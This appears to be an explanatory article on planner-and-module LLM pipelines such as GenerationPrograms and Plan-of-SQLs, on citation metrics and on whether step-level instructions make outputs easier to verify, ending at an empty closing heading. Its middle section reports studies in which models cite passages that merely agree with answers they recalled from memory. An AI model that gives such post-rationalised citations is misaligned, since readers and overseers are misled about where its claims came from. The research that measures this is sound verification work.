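# Step-level natural-language instructions in modular LLM pipelines, and whether they make reasoning easier to verify

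## What a planner-and-module system is and what can be checked in one

A planner-and-module system is software built on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which continue whatever text (the prompt) they receive. One model, the planner, reads a task and writes a short list of steps. Separate components, the modules, then carry out the steps. A module may be another language model with its own prompt, or ordinary code such as a calculator or a search engine. Engineers build systems this way partly to improve accuracy and partly so that a person can inspect the steps. Each step gives a module's name and its inputs, and in some systems the planner also adds a sentence saying what the module should do with those inputs. Much of the difficulty in checking these systems lies in working out how far that sentence can be read as an account of what the system did.

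### An invented example

Suppose a resident asks why the town's swimming pool is shut and how long the repairs will take, and a search turns up three sentences:

- S1: The council closed the Marsh Lane pool on 3 March because inspectors found cracks in the roof beams.
- S2: Engineers expect repairs to the pool to take about five months.
- S3: The pool opened in 1974 and has 900 members.

With a single model call, the question and all three sentences go into one prompt, and the model returns something like "The pool is shut because of cracks in its roof beams, and repairs should take about five months (S1, S2)." This is a good answer, but a reader who wants to know how the model reached it has only the answer and its two citations, all of which the model wrote in the same pass.

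A planner would write this instead:

```
A = compress(S1, instruction="Keep the reason for the closure; drop the date.")
B = paraphrase(S2, instruction="Say how long the repairs will take.")
C = merge(A, B, instruction="One sentence, with the reason first.")
```

The whole block is the program, or plan. `compress`, `paraphrase` and `merge` are modules, and the inputs they work on (S1, S2, and later A and B) are arguments. Each quoted sentence is a step-level instruction. Without the three instructions, the block would be an argument-based program and would still run. The notation follows *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), whose planner writes calls much like these.

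Ordinary code connects the models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Here the harness reads the program, passes each module its arguments and stores its output. The stored record of steps, inputs and outputs is the trace. In a good run, A is "The pool is shut because of cracks in its roof beams", B is "Repairs should take about five months", and C joins them.

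### Where the design comes from

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind, which answered questions about images by assembling a different neural network for each question. A grammatical parser turned "what color is the cat?" into `classify[color](attend[cat])`. The `attend` module produced a heatmap over the image, meant to be bright where the cat was, and `classify` used the heatmap and the image to give a probability for each colour. The modules were trained together on questions, images and correct answers. This training did not directly force the module labelled "cat" to find cats, so the label described only what the designers intended the module to do.

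Language models later took over the parser's job. Gupta and Kembhavi's *Visual Programming* describes VisProg, a 2023 system in which GPT-3 receives a few example tasks with their programs and writes a program for a new task without access to the image. For "Are there both ties and glasses in the picture?" the program locates and counts ties, does the same for glasses, and evaluates a logical expression on the two counts. The modules are existing vision models and Python functions, used without retraining. Each module also produces a visual summary of its inputs and output, and the interpreter combines these summaries into a trace with pictures, which the paper calls a visual rationale. Some VisProg arguments are already in English, such as the question "How many people are in the image?" passed to a question-answering module, so the distinction between an argument and an instruction was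 unclear from early on.

It nearly disappears in pipelines whose modules are themselves prompted language models. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives the task of joining the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan". The planner sends a plain question to a `split` module to get the words, then one to a letter-finding module for each word, and finally a request to a `merge` module, which returns "J R". Each request states the input and what to do with it in one sentence. Ordinary code can replace any module where it does the job better. *ART* (Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the format so that a model writes its own program for an unfamiliar task, pauses whenever it reaches a call to a tool such as a search engine, and resumes once the tool's output has been inserted. People can correct these programs by hand.

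VisProg finishes its program before any module runs. The planner of Khot and colleagues instead writes each step after seeing the answer to the previous one, and ART works in a similar way. When a system writes its steps during the run, there is no complete plan to check the run against afterwards.

### Four questions inside "verify"

Verifying the pool answer could mean checking any of at least four things, and a run can fail any one of these checks while passing the rest.

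One check is whether the inputs support the output. Suppose `merge` returns "The pool is shut because of cracks in its roof beams, and repairs should take about five weeks." The plan was sensible, the harness followed it, and the module obeyed its instruction to write one sentence with the reason first. We can also suppose that without the instruction it would have put the repairs first. But the inputs don't support the output, because B gave the repair time in months, not weeks.

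Instruction adherence means that the output does everything the instruction asked and nothing more. Suppose `compress` returns "The council closed the pool after an inspection." S1 supports every word, and the instruction clearly had an effect, because the date is gone. But the output fails this check because it omits the reason for the closure, which the instruction asked the module to keep.

A reviewer can check whether the plan was right for the task and whether the run followed it (plan adherence). If the planner picked S3 instead of S2, the final sentence, about the pool's 900 members, could be true, follow the instructions and be merged well, but it wouldn't tell the resident how long the repairs will take. Plan adherence can fail separately. If the harness skips `paraphrase` and passes S2 directly to `merge`, the final sentence may be identical, but the declared program no longer accurately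 describes the run.

Another question is whether the instruction shaped the output. The second step's instruction is "Say how long the repairs will take," but S2 contains almost nothing else, so `paraphrase` would very likely return the same B without the instruction. S2 supports B, B does as asked, and the plan was right, but a reader who thought the instruction explained B's content would be mistaken.

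These questions call for different evidence. A checker can judge support from a step's inputs and output, and adherence by also reading the instruction. Judging the plan requires the original task and the sources the planner passed over, while judging plan adherence requires a complete log. Testing the instruction's influence requires running the step again with the instruction changed or removed, or looking inside the model, because inspecting a single run from the outside cannot settle it.

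### Measuring support: entailment, precision and recall

Support has the most settled measurements of the four. They are based on entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. An informal test is whether one could honestly say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) adopt this test from earlier work and warn that ordinary language is fuzzy, so any judge of entailment reasons only approximately. The judge is usually a natural language inference model, which is trained on pairs of texts labeled for entailment.

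The usual rules for scoring citations come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Attribution recall is the average score over all statements. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it; otherwise it scores 0. Attribution precision is the average score over all citations. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant"; otherwise it scores 0. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement and the statement's other cited passages still do.

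Here is an answer of three sentences about the pool, with citations to S1, S2 and S3 as above.

| Answer sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed the pool because of cracks in its roof beams. | S1, S3 | 1 | S1: 1; S3: 0 |
| The pool has 900 members, and engineers expect about five months of repairs. | S2, S3 | 1 | S2: 1; S3: 1 |
| The council will pay for the repairs from its reserves. | S2 | 0 | S2: 0 |

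In the top row S3 has nothing about the roof, and S1 carries the sentence without it, so the citation to S3 is irrelevant. In the middle row neither source is enough alone, but dropping either one breaks the support, so both count. Nothing in S2 concerns the council's reserves, so the last sentence fails and takes its citation down with it. Two statements out of three pass, for a recall of 0.67. Three citations out of five pass, for a precision of 0.60. Attribution F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) writes as

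F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and which here gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / 1.27, or about 0.63. The harmonic mean sits nearer the lower of its two numbers, so a system cannot hide poor recall behind excellent precision.

Published F1 scores do not always equal the harmonic mean of the published precision and recall. For one baseline, Wan and colleagues report a precision of 67.3, a recall of 63.2 and an F1 of 62.7, although the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 65.2. They may have computed F1 for each answer and then averaged the scores, which is reasonable but matters when comparing papers.

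A high attribution F1 is also evidence only about support, not about the other three questions, because the formula doesn't include the instruction, plan or task. Gao and colleagues point out that a system can score almost perfectly by copying out the top search result and citing it, which is why they also score fluency and correctness. For the pool question, printing S3 and citing it would earn an F1 of 1.

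### A source that agrees and a source that was used

Even for support, what the score measures differs from what readers tend to infer from a citation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the output, and plausible if it is merely convincing. A citation is a small explanation and can be plausible without being faithful. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attributions, which name a source that supports the statement, from contributive attributions, which name a source that helped produce it. Corroboration depends only on the texts, so a sentence has the same corroborating sources whichever model wrote it, whereas contribution depends on the particular model. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data, by asking how the model would have behaved had it trained without the document. Later authors, including Wan and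 colleagues, also use the term for passages in the prompt.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the gap between correct and faithful citations with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model has a document in its prompt stating that the capital is Berlin, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may equally have learned the answer in training and then looked for a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases, so Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement, which is the usual condition, and also had a causal effect on it.

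To test for post-rationalisation, researchers took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, pasted them into other documents and asked the questions again. When the model repeated the same statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% applies only to planted phrases and does not measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, though it is often quoted that way.

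*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests this more directly. It replaces a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asks the question again. A model that repeats the original fact must have it from memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify, and the rate varied with how far the date was shifted. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

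Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment checkers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart. They attribute this to the model choosing a passage that agrees with what it has already written. That explanation seems right for ordinary use, since a passage that agrees will pass any entailment check. But it does not quite fit their measurement, because the checkers read the altered passages, and for one of the models the cited passage contained the remembered value in none of 35 cases. A careful reader would have caught the mismatch. Some of the failure there looks like checkers overlooking a swapped date, which better checkers could fix, but no checker that tests only whether a passage supports a claim can fix the Berlin case.

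In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated what leads a model to cite by copying internal activations between runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant document. The decision to cite depended largely on whether the same name occurred in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering, though they studied only one model on simple factual questions.

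A planner-and-module system narrows down which inputs could have influenced each part of the answer. If the harness gave `paraphrase` only S2 and an instruction, then S1 and S3 could have influenced B only through the instruction, which the planner wrote with access to all three sentences. In a single call, anything in the prompt could have influenced any part of the answer. The module's own memory is still a possible source. Wan and colleagues describe the attributions they read off their programs as contributive, which is fair if it means that the modules received the cited sentences, but the trace doesn't show whether the modules used them. It also doesn't show whether an instruction affected the output. The trace can establish that `merge` received the words "with the reason first", but a module that puts reasons first by default would leave the same trace.

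## Building a pipeline whose steps carry instructions

The pool example's notation comes from GenerationPrograms. This system is useful to examine in detail because Wan, Hirsch and colleagues published the prompts for its planner and modules, and measured the design's drawbacks as well as its benefits. It has the narrow task of answering a question from a set of documents and citing the source sentences behind each sentence of the answer. It can also summarize several documents in the same way.

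### From the question to a program

Ordinary software first splits the documents into sentences and numbers them S1, S2 and so on. The planner, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the numbered sentences, the question and a few example programs. Its prompt describes an accurate, engaging and concise answer, but tells the planner to write a bulleted list of Python function calls instead of the answer. Each bullet becomes one sentence of the answer.

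The planner chooses from three functions. `paraphrase` rewords one sentence and keeps its meaning, `compression` shortens one sentence, and `fusion` merges several into one. Each accepts an optional instruction, for which the prompt suggests a style or sentence structure for `paraphrase`, the parts to preserve for `compression`, and the parts to prioritize for `fusion`. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues say they also support extraction, which in summarization usually means copying source text unchanged. But the planner prompt they printed for question answering has no extraction function, and the other three functions account for every module call in their statistics on the two question-answering datasets.

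Calls can nest. Written as a single bullet with the real function names, the pool program would be:

```
- fusion(
    compression(S1, instruction="Keep the reason for the closure; drop the date."),
    paraphrase(S2, instruction="Say how long the repairs will take."),
    instruction="One sentence, with the reason first.")
```

This is a tree with `fusion` at the root and S1 and S2 at the leaves, and the harness processes it from the leaves up. A five-sentence answer needs five trees, none of which uses another's output.

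Before any module runs, a parser for Python code converts each bullet into function names and arguments. Separate code then checks that every name is on the list of supported modules and that the arguments are valid, so the planner cannot trigger any other function by naming it. Programs rarely failed these checks. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues describe two invalid programs from GPT-4o across both question-answering datasets. One lacked a closing parenthesis, probably because the planner had reached its length limit. The other lacked the second argument of a `compression` call. In the planner's prompt, that argument is the instruction, which is optional, so the parser may have been stricter than the prompt.

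The harness, not a model, produces the citations by collecting the sentence numbers at the leaves of each tree. The pool sentence would therefore cite S1 and S2, even if `fusion` had dropped everything that came from S2.

### What a module sees

All three modules are prompted language models. The `compression` prompt, for example, contains a few lines describing the task, a request to output only the compressed sentence, and one slot each for the instruction and the source sentence. None of the three prompts has a slot for the user's question.

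This makes the instruction more important than its optional status suggests. A `compression` module that receives only S1 cannot determine whether the resident wants the reason for the closure or the date. The planner has access to the question, but it can pass on what the question requires only through the instruction or its choice of sentences. The architecture therefore gives good reason to expect instructions to matter, at least for sentences that contain more than the answer needs.

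A step's instruction can also conflict with its module's standing prompt. The prompt for `compression` requires the module to maintain the sentence's original meaning, and the prompt for `fusion` requires it to retain all the differences between its inputs. An instruction to focus on one part of a sentence makes both requirements harder to meet. The prompts also require the module to follow any instruction, but they don't explain what to give up when the two conflict.

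Modules also don't receive the neighbouring sentences of the document or the answer. If a source sentence begins "These skills", a module given only that sentence can't identify the skills. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues suggest adding a module that rewrites such sentences to stand on their own, which would require only a new entry in the planner's prompt and a prompt for the new module.

### The program on religious education

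One of the printed programs uses four bullets, with no nesting, to answer the question "Should religious education be taught in public schools?" from a long document. Its instructions are paraphrased here.

| Call | What the instruction asks for |
|---|---|
| `paraphrase(S4)` | Stress how students benefit from meeting texts of different religions |
| `fusion(S6, S7)` | Bring out the historical link between religion and progress in science |
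| `compression(S12)` | Focus on why it matters to examine other cultures and their perspectives |
| `fusion(S15, S16)` | Stress how exploring cultures builds empathy and critical thinking |

According to S4, texts from different religions can help students learn "when shared in context" for the development of societies. In the output, the texts help students learn "by providing context" for that development. This turns a condition on how teachers present the texts into a benefit of the texts. The instruction to give benefits may have caused this change, or the module may just have smoothed out an awkward phrase, but the citation to S4 looks equally good either way.

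S6 suggests that students examine the correlation between religion and the advancement of science, and S7 gives the example of calculus, trigonometry and Islam. The `fusion` module joined them with "for instance, by researching" and changed almost nothing else. Both sentences were already about the historical link specified in the instruction. A reader can confirm that the output fits the instruction, but `fusion(S6, S7)` without the instruction would probably have produced much the same sentence.

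The clearest match between instruction and output is in the third bullet. S12 describes a way for teachers to bring religion into the classroom, by examining different cultures, their perspectives and their "sources of motivation". The instruction includes cultures and perspectives but not motivation, and the module dropped motivation. However, the module did not follow the part of the instruction about why examining cultures matters. The output still presents this only as something teachers can do.

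In the last bullet, S15 links exploring diverse cultures to empathy and critical thinking. S16 is advice to teachers that "you can help students apply these skills" to problems that need brainstorming. The merged sentence turns this advice into a prediction that students who explore other cultures are also likelier to brainstorm viable solutions. A strict reader would mark the merged sentence as only partly supported, and would find the problem quickly because there are only two source sentences to check.

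The comparison answer, which a single model call wrote along with its citations, is much harder to check. Its opening claim, that the question is complex and contentious, has no citation. Its next claim, about historical understanding, empathy and critical thinking, cites 20 sentences, S4 through S23. But it then covers the Supreme Court and the First Amendment, which the four-bullet program leaves out. The question was whether schools should teach religion, and the program produced only reasons to teach it and ways to do so. Checking each bullet against its sources would not reveal this omission.

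### Scores against a single prompt

That single-call method is the baseline throughout the paper, under the name ALCE. Strictly, ALCE is the benchmark for cited answers that Gao and colleagues built, and the baseline is its simplest prompting method, in which the prompt contains the passages, some example answers, and an instruction to cite while writing.

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues compared the two methods on two question-answering datasets. ASQA has 948 ambiguous test questions that each need several short facts to answer and come with about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of source text. LFQA has only 45 questions, but its documents average about 9,100 tokens. The attribution F1 scores were as follows.

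| Planner or writer, and what it cites | ASQA: ALCE | ASQA: programs | LFQA: ALCE | LFQA: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, documents | 62.7 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o, sentences | 54.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, documents | 72.0 | 80.6 | 62.1 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, sentences | 56.2 | 68.9 | 52.4 | 86.3 |

Programs do better in every row, and the paper also reports better attribution on multi-document summarization. One concern is that GPT-4o wrote the programs and the answers and also judged support on LFQA. The Llama rows reduce this concern, because there GPT-4o judged another model's text and the gap remained. When two people checked 50 of GPT-4o's verdicts, half of them positive, it agreed with them 78.1% of the time. That much error would matter for a difference of two or three points, but the errors would have to favor programs strongly to produce a difference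 of 39.

Much of the gain seems to come from attaching a citation to every sentence automatically, and a smaller part from writing sentences that their sources support better. With GPT-4o citing documents, ALCE left 25.8% of its output uncited on ASQA and 40.0% on LFQA, while the programs left none uncited. An uncited sentence scores 0 for recall, so ALCE's recall could hardly have exceeded 74 on ASQA or 60 on LFQA. It reached 63.2 and 46.8, which implies that about 85% of the sentences it did cite on ASQA had full support, and about 78% on LFQA. Recall for the programs was 91.6 and 91.1. By this rough estimate, about three-quarters of the recall gap would have disappeared if ALCE's uncited sentences had come with citations as good as its others.

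Some of the uncited sentences may not have needed a citation, such as a harmless opening that calls the topic "complex and contentious." GenerationPrograms has no function for writing such a sentence, because every sentence it writes has to start from a source.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a summarization pipeline that also links every output sentence to a stored span of source text, however badly its models perform, but warns that the text may not support the sentence. Similarly, GenerationPrograms' zero rate of uncited sentences guarantees only that every sentence has a citation. Its precision and recall measure how good those citations are, and neither is perfect. When the programs cited individual sentences, precision was about 77 on both datasets, well below recall, which was 85.3 on ASQA and 93.7 on LFQA. One likely reason for the lower precision is that the harness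 keeps citing an input even after a module has dropped its content.

Citing sentences is generally harder than citing documents. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested models from 8 to 120 billion parameters and found that forcing fine-grained citations lowered attribution quality by 16% to 276% compared with the best level of detail. With GPT-4o, the F1 of programs also fell by 7.7 points on ASQA and 11.6 on LFQA when the citations became finer.

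### What the programs cost

On ASQA, exact match, the standard test of correctness, fell from 44.0 with ALCE to 41.0 with programs. Exact match is the share of a question's known short answers that appear word for word in the output. On LFQA, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence an output shares with a reference answer, fell from 39.4 to 32.3. Programs were also slower, averaging 12.7 seconds per LFQA question compared with 3.7 for ALCE, because the planner has to finish before the modules can start. Separate trees could run in parallel, but within a tree the outer calls must wait for the inner ones.

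Wan, Hirsch and colleagues think the lost correctness is mostly due to style. ALCE's prompt uses finished answers as examples, so the model imitates their length and tone. The planner's prompt uses programs as examples, and the modules produce the final text from the source sentences. That text is usually longer and wordier, which ROUGE-L penalizes even when the content is right. Gao and colleagues had already avoided ROUGE for long answers for similar reasons.

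Two further tests on LFQA found no loss, which supports this explanation. In the first, a language model judged correctness and gave ALCE 87.5 and the programs 86.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, two people not involved in the research rated 25 answers from each system against the reference answers on a scale of 1 to 5, giving ALCE an average of 3.8 and the programs 4.3 (p = 0.03). Twenty-five questions is a small sample, but it is more than half of this dataset.

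The case is weaker for ASQA, where nobody repeated these tests. Exact match doesn't penalize a wordy answer, and a longer answer can include more of the required strings. Rewording could explain part of the drop, for example if a module turned an exact date into "autumn 1783". It is equally possible that the planner skipped sentences containing some of the answers. The ASQA drop was larger with Llama, from 51.8 to 46.1.

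On LFQA, summarizing the documents before planning raised the programs' ROUGE-L from 32.3 to 39.2, almost equal to plain ALCE, but lowered attribution F1 from 94.4 to 88.1. GPT-4o wrote the summaries by extracting relevant sentences and then rewriting them. On ASQA, the same step lowered both scores. Summarizing also adds a model call whose output becomes the new source, so a citation leads to a document through a summary that another model wrote.

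A language-model judge gave the text assembled from independent sentences the same rather low scores as the other method's text: 3.0 out of 5 for coherence and 1.3 out of 3 for fluency.

### Tasks the system leaves out

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues state that complex reasoning, multi-hop inference (reaching a conclusion by chaining several facts) and logic puzzles are outside the system's scope. This follows from what the functions do. Suppose the resident asks when the pool will reopen. S1 gives the closing date, 3 March, and S2 gives about five months of repairs. `fusion` can put these facts in one sentence, but reaching "August" requires adding the five months to the closing date and assuming that work began at once. The planner could write "work out the reopening month" in the instruction, and the module might well do so, but the reasoning would then take place inside a single model call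 and would not be visible in the program.

"Reasoning" therefore has a limited meaning for this system. A reader can see which sentences the planner chose and what it instructed the modules to do with them, but would see the steps of an argument only if the planner had modules for them.

### The comparisons that are missing

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues call the optional instructions the most critical distinction between their system and earlier ones, but no experiment in the paper removes them. The full results for question answering compare programs with ALCE, and the two methods differ in many ways. Programs plan before writing, give each module a few sentences instead of whole documents, attach citations automatically, and carry instructions. Any of these could be responsible for better attribution. The arithmetic on uncited sentences suggests that a large part of the improvement comes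 from automatic citation, which would work just as well with bare sentence numbers.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because the instruction field is already optional. A researcher could keep the planner's trees, blank out every instruction, run the modules again and compare the answers. If attribution F1 did not change, the published gains could no longer count as evidence for the instructions, although the instructions might still make answers more relevant or help readers.

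The paper contains no user study of verification, so it doesn't measure whether readers who see the program find errors faster, or find more of them, than readers who see only citations. Its human participants rated answers for correctness and checked the judge's verdicts. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues leave such a study to future work, along with the question of how best to show programs to users.

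*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, did measure something close to this. Its system selects short source segments, plans which of them belong together in a sentence, and writes the sentences one by one, so the selected segments serve as citations. The system significantly reduced the time needed for fact verification. This result favours short, precise citations, which GenerationPrograms also offers, but it cannot be credited to instructions because the earlier system has no planner that writes an instruction for each step. The gap is common in the field. *PaperTrail* (2026), which links claims in an answer to claims and evidence in scientific papers, notes that "little work has studied how experts actually use provenance cues in context."

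### Later systems

Several papers from 2026 still label how each sentence relates to its source, but drop the program. *GenProve* has the model end every factual sentence with a tag that gives a document number, a sentence number and a relation (quotation, compression or inference). *TRACER* uses similar labels for agents that call tools such as a search engine. It also requires the model to copy the supporting text exactly, which ordinary code can check character by character. These labels can cover inference, which GenerationPrograms has no function for. But a "compression" tag is the model's description of a sentence it has just written, whereas `compression` in GenerationPrograms determines which prompt the harness runs, so the trace there reliably shows at least which prompt was used.

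In the closest descendant, *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about videos and cite time ranges in the picture or sound. Their planner can call `find_event` to search for a moment, `describe` to put a segment into words, and `synthesize` to draw a conclusion from the descriptions. Both `describe` and `synthesize` take an instruction. `synthesize` has no access to the video, so it has to work from the evidence that earlier steps collected. It does the kind of deduction that GenerationPrograms excluded.

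They tried four kinds of program with Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense, a dataset that mostly tests recognition of sights and sounds. The programs come in two styles. "Narrative" programs follow GenerationPrograms and produce natural-language text at every step, while "logic" programs look like ordinary code, with loops, conditions and counts. Each style has two versions, one where the planner gives the time ranges and one where it leaves them to the search tool. The grounding score below is attribution F1 multiplied by the share of checkable sentences that have a citation.

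| Method | Grounding score | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One call, citing while writing | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Answer first, citations added afterwards | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Logic program, planner gives times | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Logic program, search tool finds times | 76.4 | 60.0 |
| Narrative program, planner gives times | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Narrative program, search tool finds times | 74.2 | 58.6 |

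On average, the programs gained 9.6 points of grounding over the single call and lost 7.4 points of accuracy. Unlike the ROUGE-L loss on LFQA, the accuracy loss can't be due to style, because each answer is a letter that is either right or wrong. Compared with adding citations afterwards, the narrative program whose planner gives the times gained only 1.7 points of grounding and lost 11.3 of accuracy. The test used about 100 questions, so the differences between program types could easily be noise. Wan, Wang and colleagues also did not run the programs without instructions. They report a drop from 90.0% to 84.7% on Video-MMMU, a harder dataset built on teaching videos, although their main table gives the same model 86.8% there without programs or citations.

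They suspect that the programs find the right evidence but fail to combine it correctly in the last step. In one example, the question is how many times a high note appears, and the correct answer is twice. The narrative programs returned vague or invented counts. One logic program used the search tool to find candidate moments and counted too many, while the other checked time ranges its planner had already set and got the right answer.

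## Choosing what each step says: identifiers, instructions or code

GenerationPrograms attaches an English instruction to a sentence number. Some other planners give only the number, and others write the step as code that runs without a language model. This choice determines what a reader can learn from a single step and which mistakes ordinary software can catch.

Suppose the town keeps a table of its pools. Row 1 is Marsh Lane, which is shut and has 900 members. Row 2 is Mill Road, which is open and has 120. Row 3 is Eastfield, also open, with 640. If the resident asks about pools with more than 500 members, one step of the program has to filter the table. A planner could write that step in any of these ways:

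```
select_rows(1, 3)
select_rows(pools, instruction="Keep the pools with more than 500 members.")
SELECT * FROM pools WHERE members > 500
```

The row numbers show which rows the planner chose, but not why. If the planner had written `select_rows(1, 2, 3)`, a reader could see that Mill Road was included, but not whether the planner had misread the table or used a lower limit. The instruction gives the reason, but a language model still has to pick the rows, so the reader must compare the model's output with the table. The last version is a database query in SQL. It gives the rule, and anyone who runs the query on this table will get rows 1 and 3.

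A query can still return wrong results on untidy data. The database engine SQLite treats text as greater than any number, so a cell containing "about 90" passes the test `members > 500`. A language model would probably interpret that cell correctly.

### Steps that give only identifiers

Two text systems that preceded GenerationPrograms are close to the first version. *Summarization Programs* (Saha and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tree structure that GenerationPrograms uses. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues point out that it needed fine-tuning on artificial examples labeled with programs, and that finding valid programs for those examples took complex preprocessing. They describe *Attribute First, then Generate* as limited to one operation, fusing two sentences. In both systems a reader can see which pieces of text went into each output sentence and, at most, which operation combined them.

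Chain-of-Table, a 2024 system for answering questions about tables, has a wider choice of operations, but a language model fills in their arguments without giving reasons. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) criticizes it for this. In the paper's example, a reader cannot tell why `f_select_row()` kept certain rows, including row 3, which is irrelevant to the question. The last operation, `simple_query()`, gives the remaining table to a language model, which returns the answer without showing how it got there.

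The trace in that example is still useful, because it shows row 3 and so lets a careful reader find the mistake. But the reader can't tell what caused the mistake, and so can't predict whether it will happen again on the next table.

### One source behind two sentences

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues argue for instructions because one source can support more than one output sentence. In their example, the question is where the Ohio River starts and finishes. Source sentence S3 gives the river's location, its length of 981 miles, its start in Pittsburgh, where the Allegheny and Monongahela rivers meet, and its end at Cairo, Illinois. S17 repeats the length and the end, and adds that the Ohio is the largest tributary of the Mississippi. The answer has one sentence about the start and another about the length and the end, and the program uses S3 for both.

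| Call without its instruction | What the answer needs from S3 | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| `compression(S3)` | The start in Pittsburgh | "Focus on the starting point of the Ohio River." |
| `fusion(S3, S17)` | The length and the end at Cairo | "Combine these sentences to describe the length and endpoint of the Ohio River." |

From the calls alone, a reader can see that both sentences use S3 but has to work out how. `compression(S3)` could produce a short sentence about any fact in S3, and `fusion(S3, S17)` could just as easily produce one about tributaries. With the instructions, the reader knows what to look for in S3 before reading the output.

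Part of this problem comes from numbering whole sentences. A planner could instead point to the phrase about Pittsburgh, much as *Attribute First* points to short segments. A reader would then know which part of S3 the planner had selected, and ordinary code could confirm that the phrase exists. Exact pointers are less useful for showing how to combine sources. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues note that when a system summarizes several news reports, the planner can instruct `fusion` to emphasize either what the reports have in common or where they disagree. The pointers would be the same in both cases, so a reader would need the instruction to know which one `fusion` should emphasize.

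The Ohio River program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wan, Hirsch and colleagues gave the planner a finished reference answer and asked for a program that could recreate it. The instructions therefore don't record how anyone wrote that answer, and the planner may have produced them by describing the answer's two sentences. When the modules ran the program, `fusion` also did more than its instruction specified.

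Not every program reuses its sources. The four bullets on religious education, for example, draw on six sentences and use each once. Instructions can still help there, but not by resolving this ambiguity.

### English steps translated into queries

Nguyen and colleagues built a system, Plan-of-SQLs, that gives the reader an English step and gives the computer a query. Suppose the resident asks how many open pools have more than 500 members. For the table above, Plan-of-SQLs would produce something like this:

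| Step in English | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Select the rows where status is open. | `SELECT * FROM pools WHERE status = 'open'` | Mill Road, Eastfield |
| Select the rows where members is over 500. | `SELECT * FROM table1 WHERE members > 500` | Eastfield |
| Count the rows. | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM table2` | 1 |

The planner, a language model, receives the table, the question and some example plans, and writes all the steps in English before any of them runs. A language model then uses a second prompt to translate the first step into SQL, based on the current table. SQLite runs the query, and the result becomes the table for the next step. The last query returns the answer, so no language model has to work it out from the final table.

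Each step must be "atomic", meaning that it can contain at most one condition, involving at most one column. An experienced programmer would put both filters above into one query, but this rule requires two. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a model is less likely to mistranslate a short step and that its effect is easier for a person to follow. However, a model judge verified answers almost as well without the rule. The user also sees the intermediate tables, where yellow marks the rows and columns that a step selected and green marks the cells that met its condition.

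Nguyen and colleagues claim these explanations are 100% faithful because the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. That is true of the queries, but a model translates each English step into a query and can get it wrong. If the second step became `members > 50`, the English would still read "over 500" and the answer would be 2. A reader would have to check the query or the highlighted table to catch this error, since the English alone doesn't reveal it.

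The claim also has an exception when a query fails to run, because a language model then answers the question directly from the table instead of through a chain of queries. This happened for 3.16% of the questions in TabFact, a dataset of true-or-false statements about tables, and for 13.58% in WikiTQ, which has more complex questions.

Splitting the question into steps seems to produce more accurate answers than writing one large query. With GPT-3.5, Plan-of-SQLs scored 78.3% on TabFact, while a method that wrote a single SQL command scored 64.7%. On WikiTQ, Plan-of-SQLs scored lower than Chain-of-Table with GPT-3.5 (54.8% vs. 59.9%) but higher with GPT-4o-mini (59.3% vs. 55.6%). On TabFact, it scored slightly lower than Chain-of-Table with both models.

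Plan-of-SQLs also needs only about four model calls for a WikiTQ question, while Chain-of-Table needs up to 25 and DATER, an older method, needs 100. Much of this difference arises because the other methods generate many candidates and take the most common result.

The method works because filtering, sorting and counting have exact definitions. No query could perform `paraphrase`. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a dataset that asks for full-sentence answers, they had to add a final language-model call. They also say the system does not yet handle tables with merged cells or nested headers, which are common outside benchmarks.

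### English beside code, and English as the program

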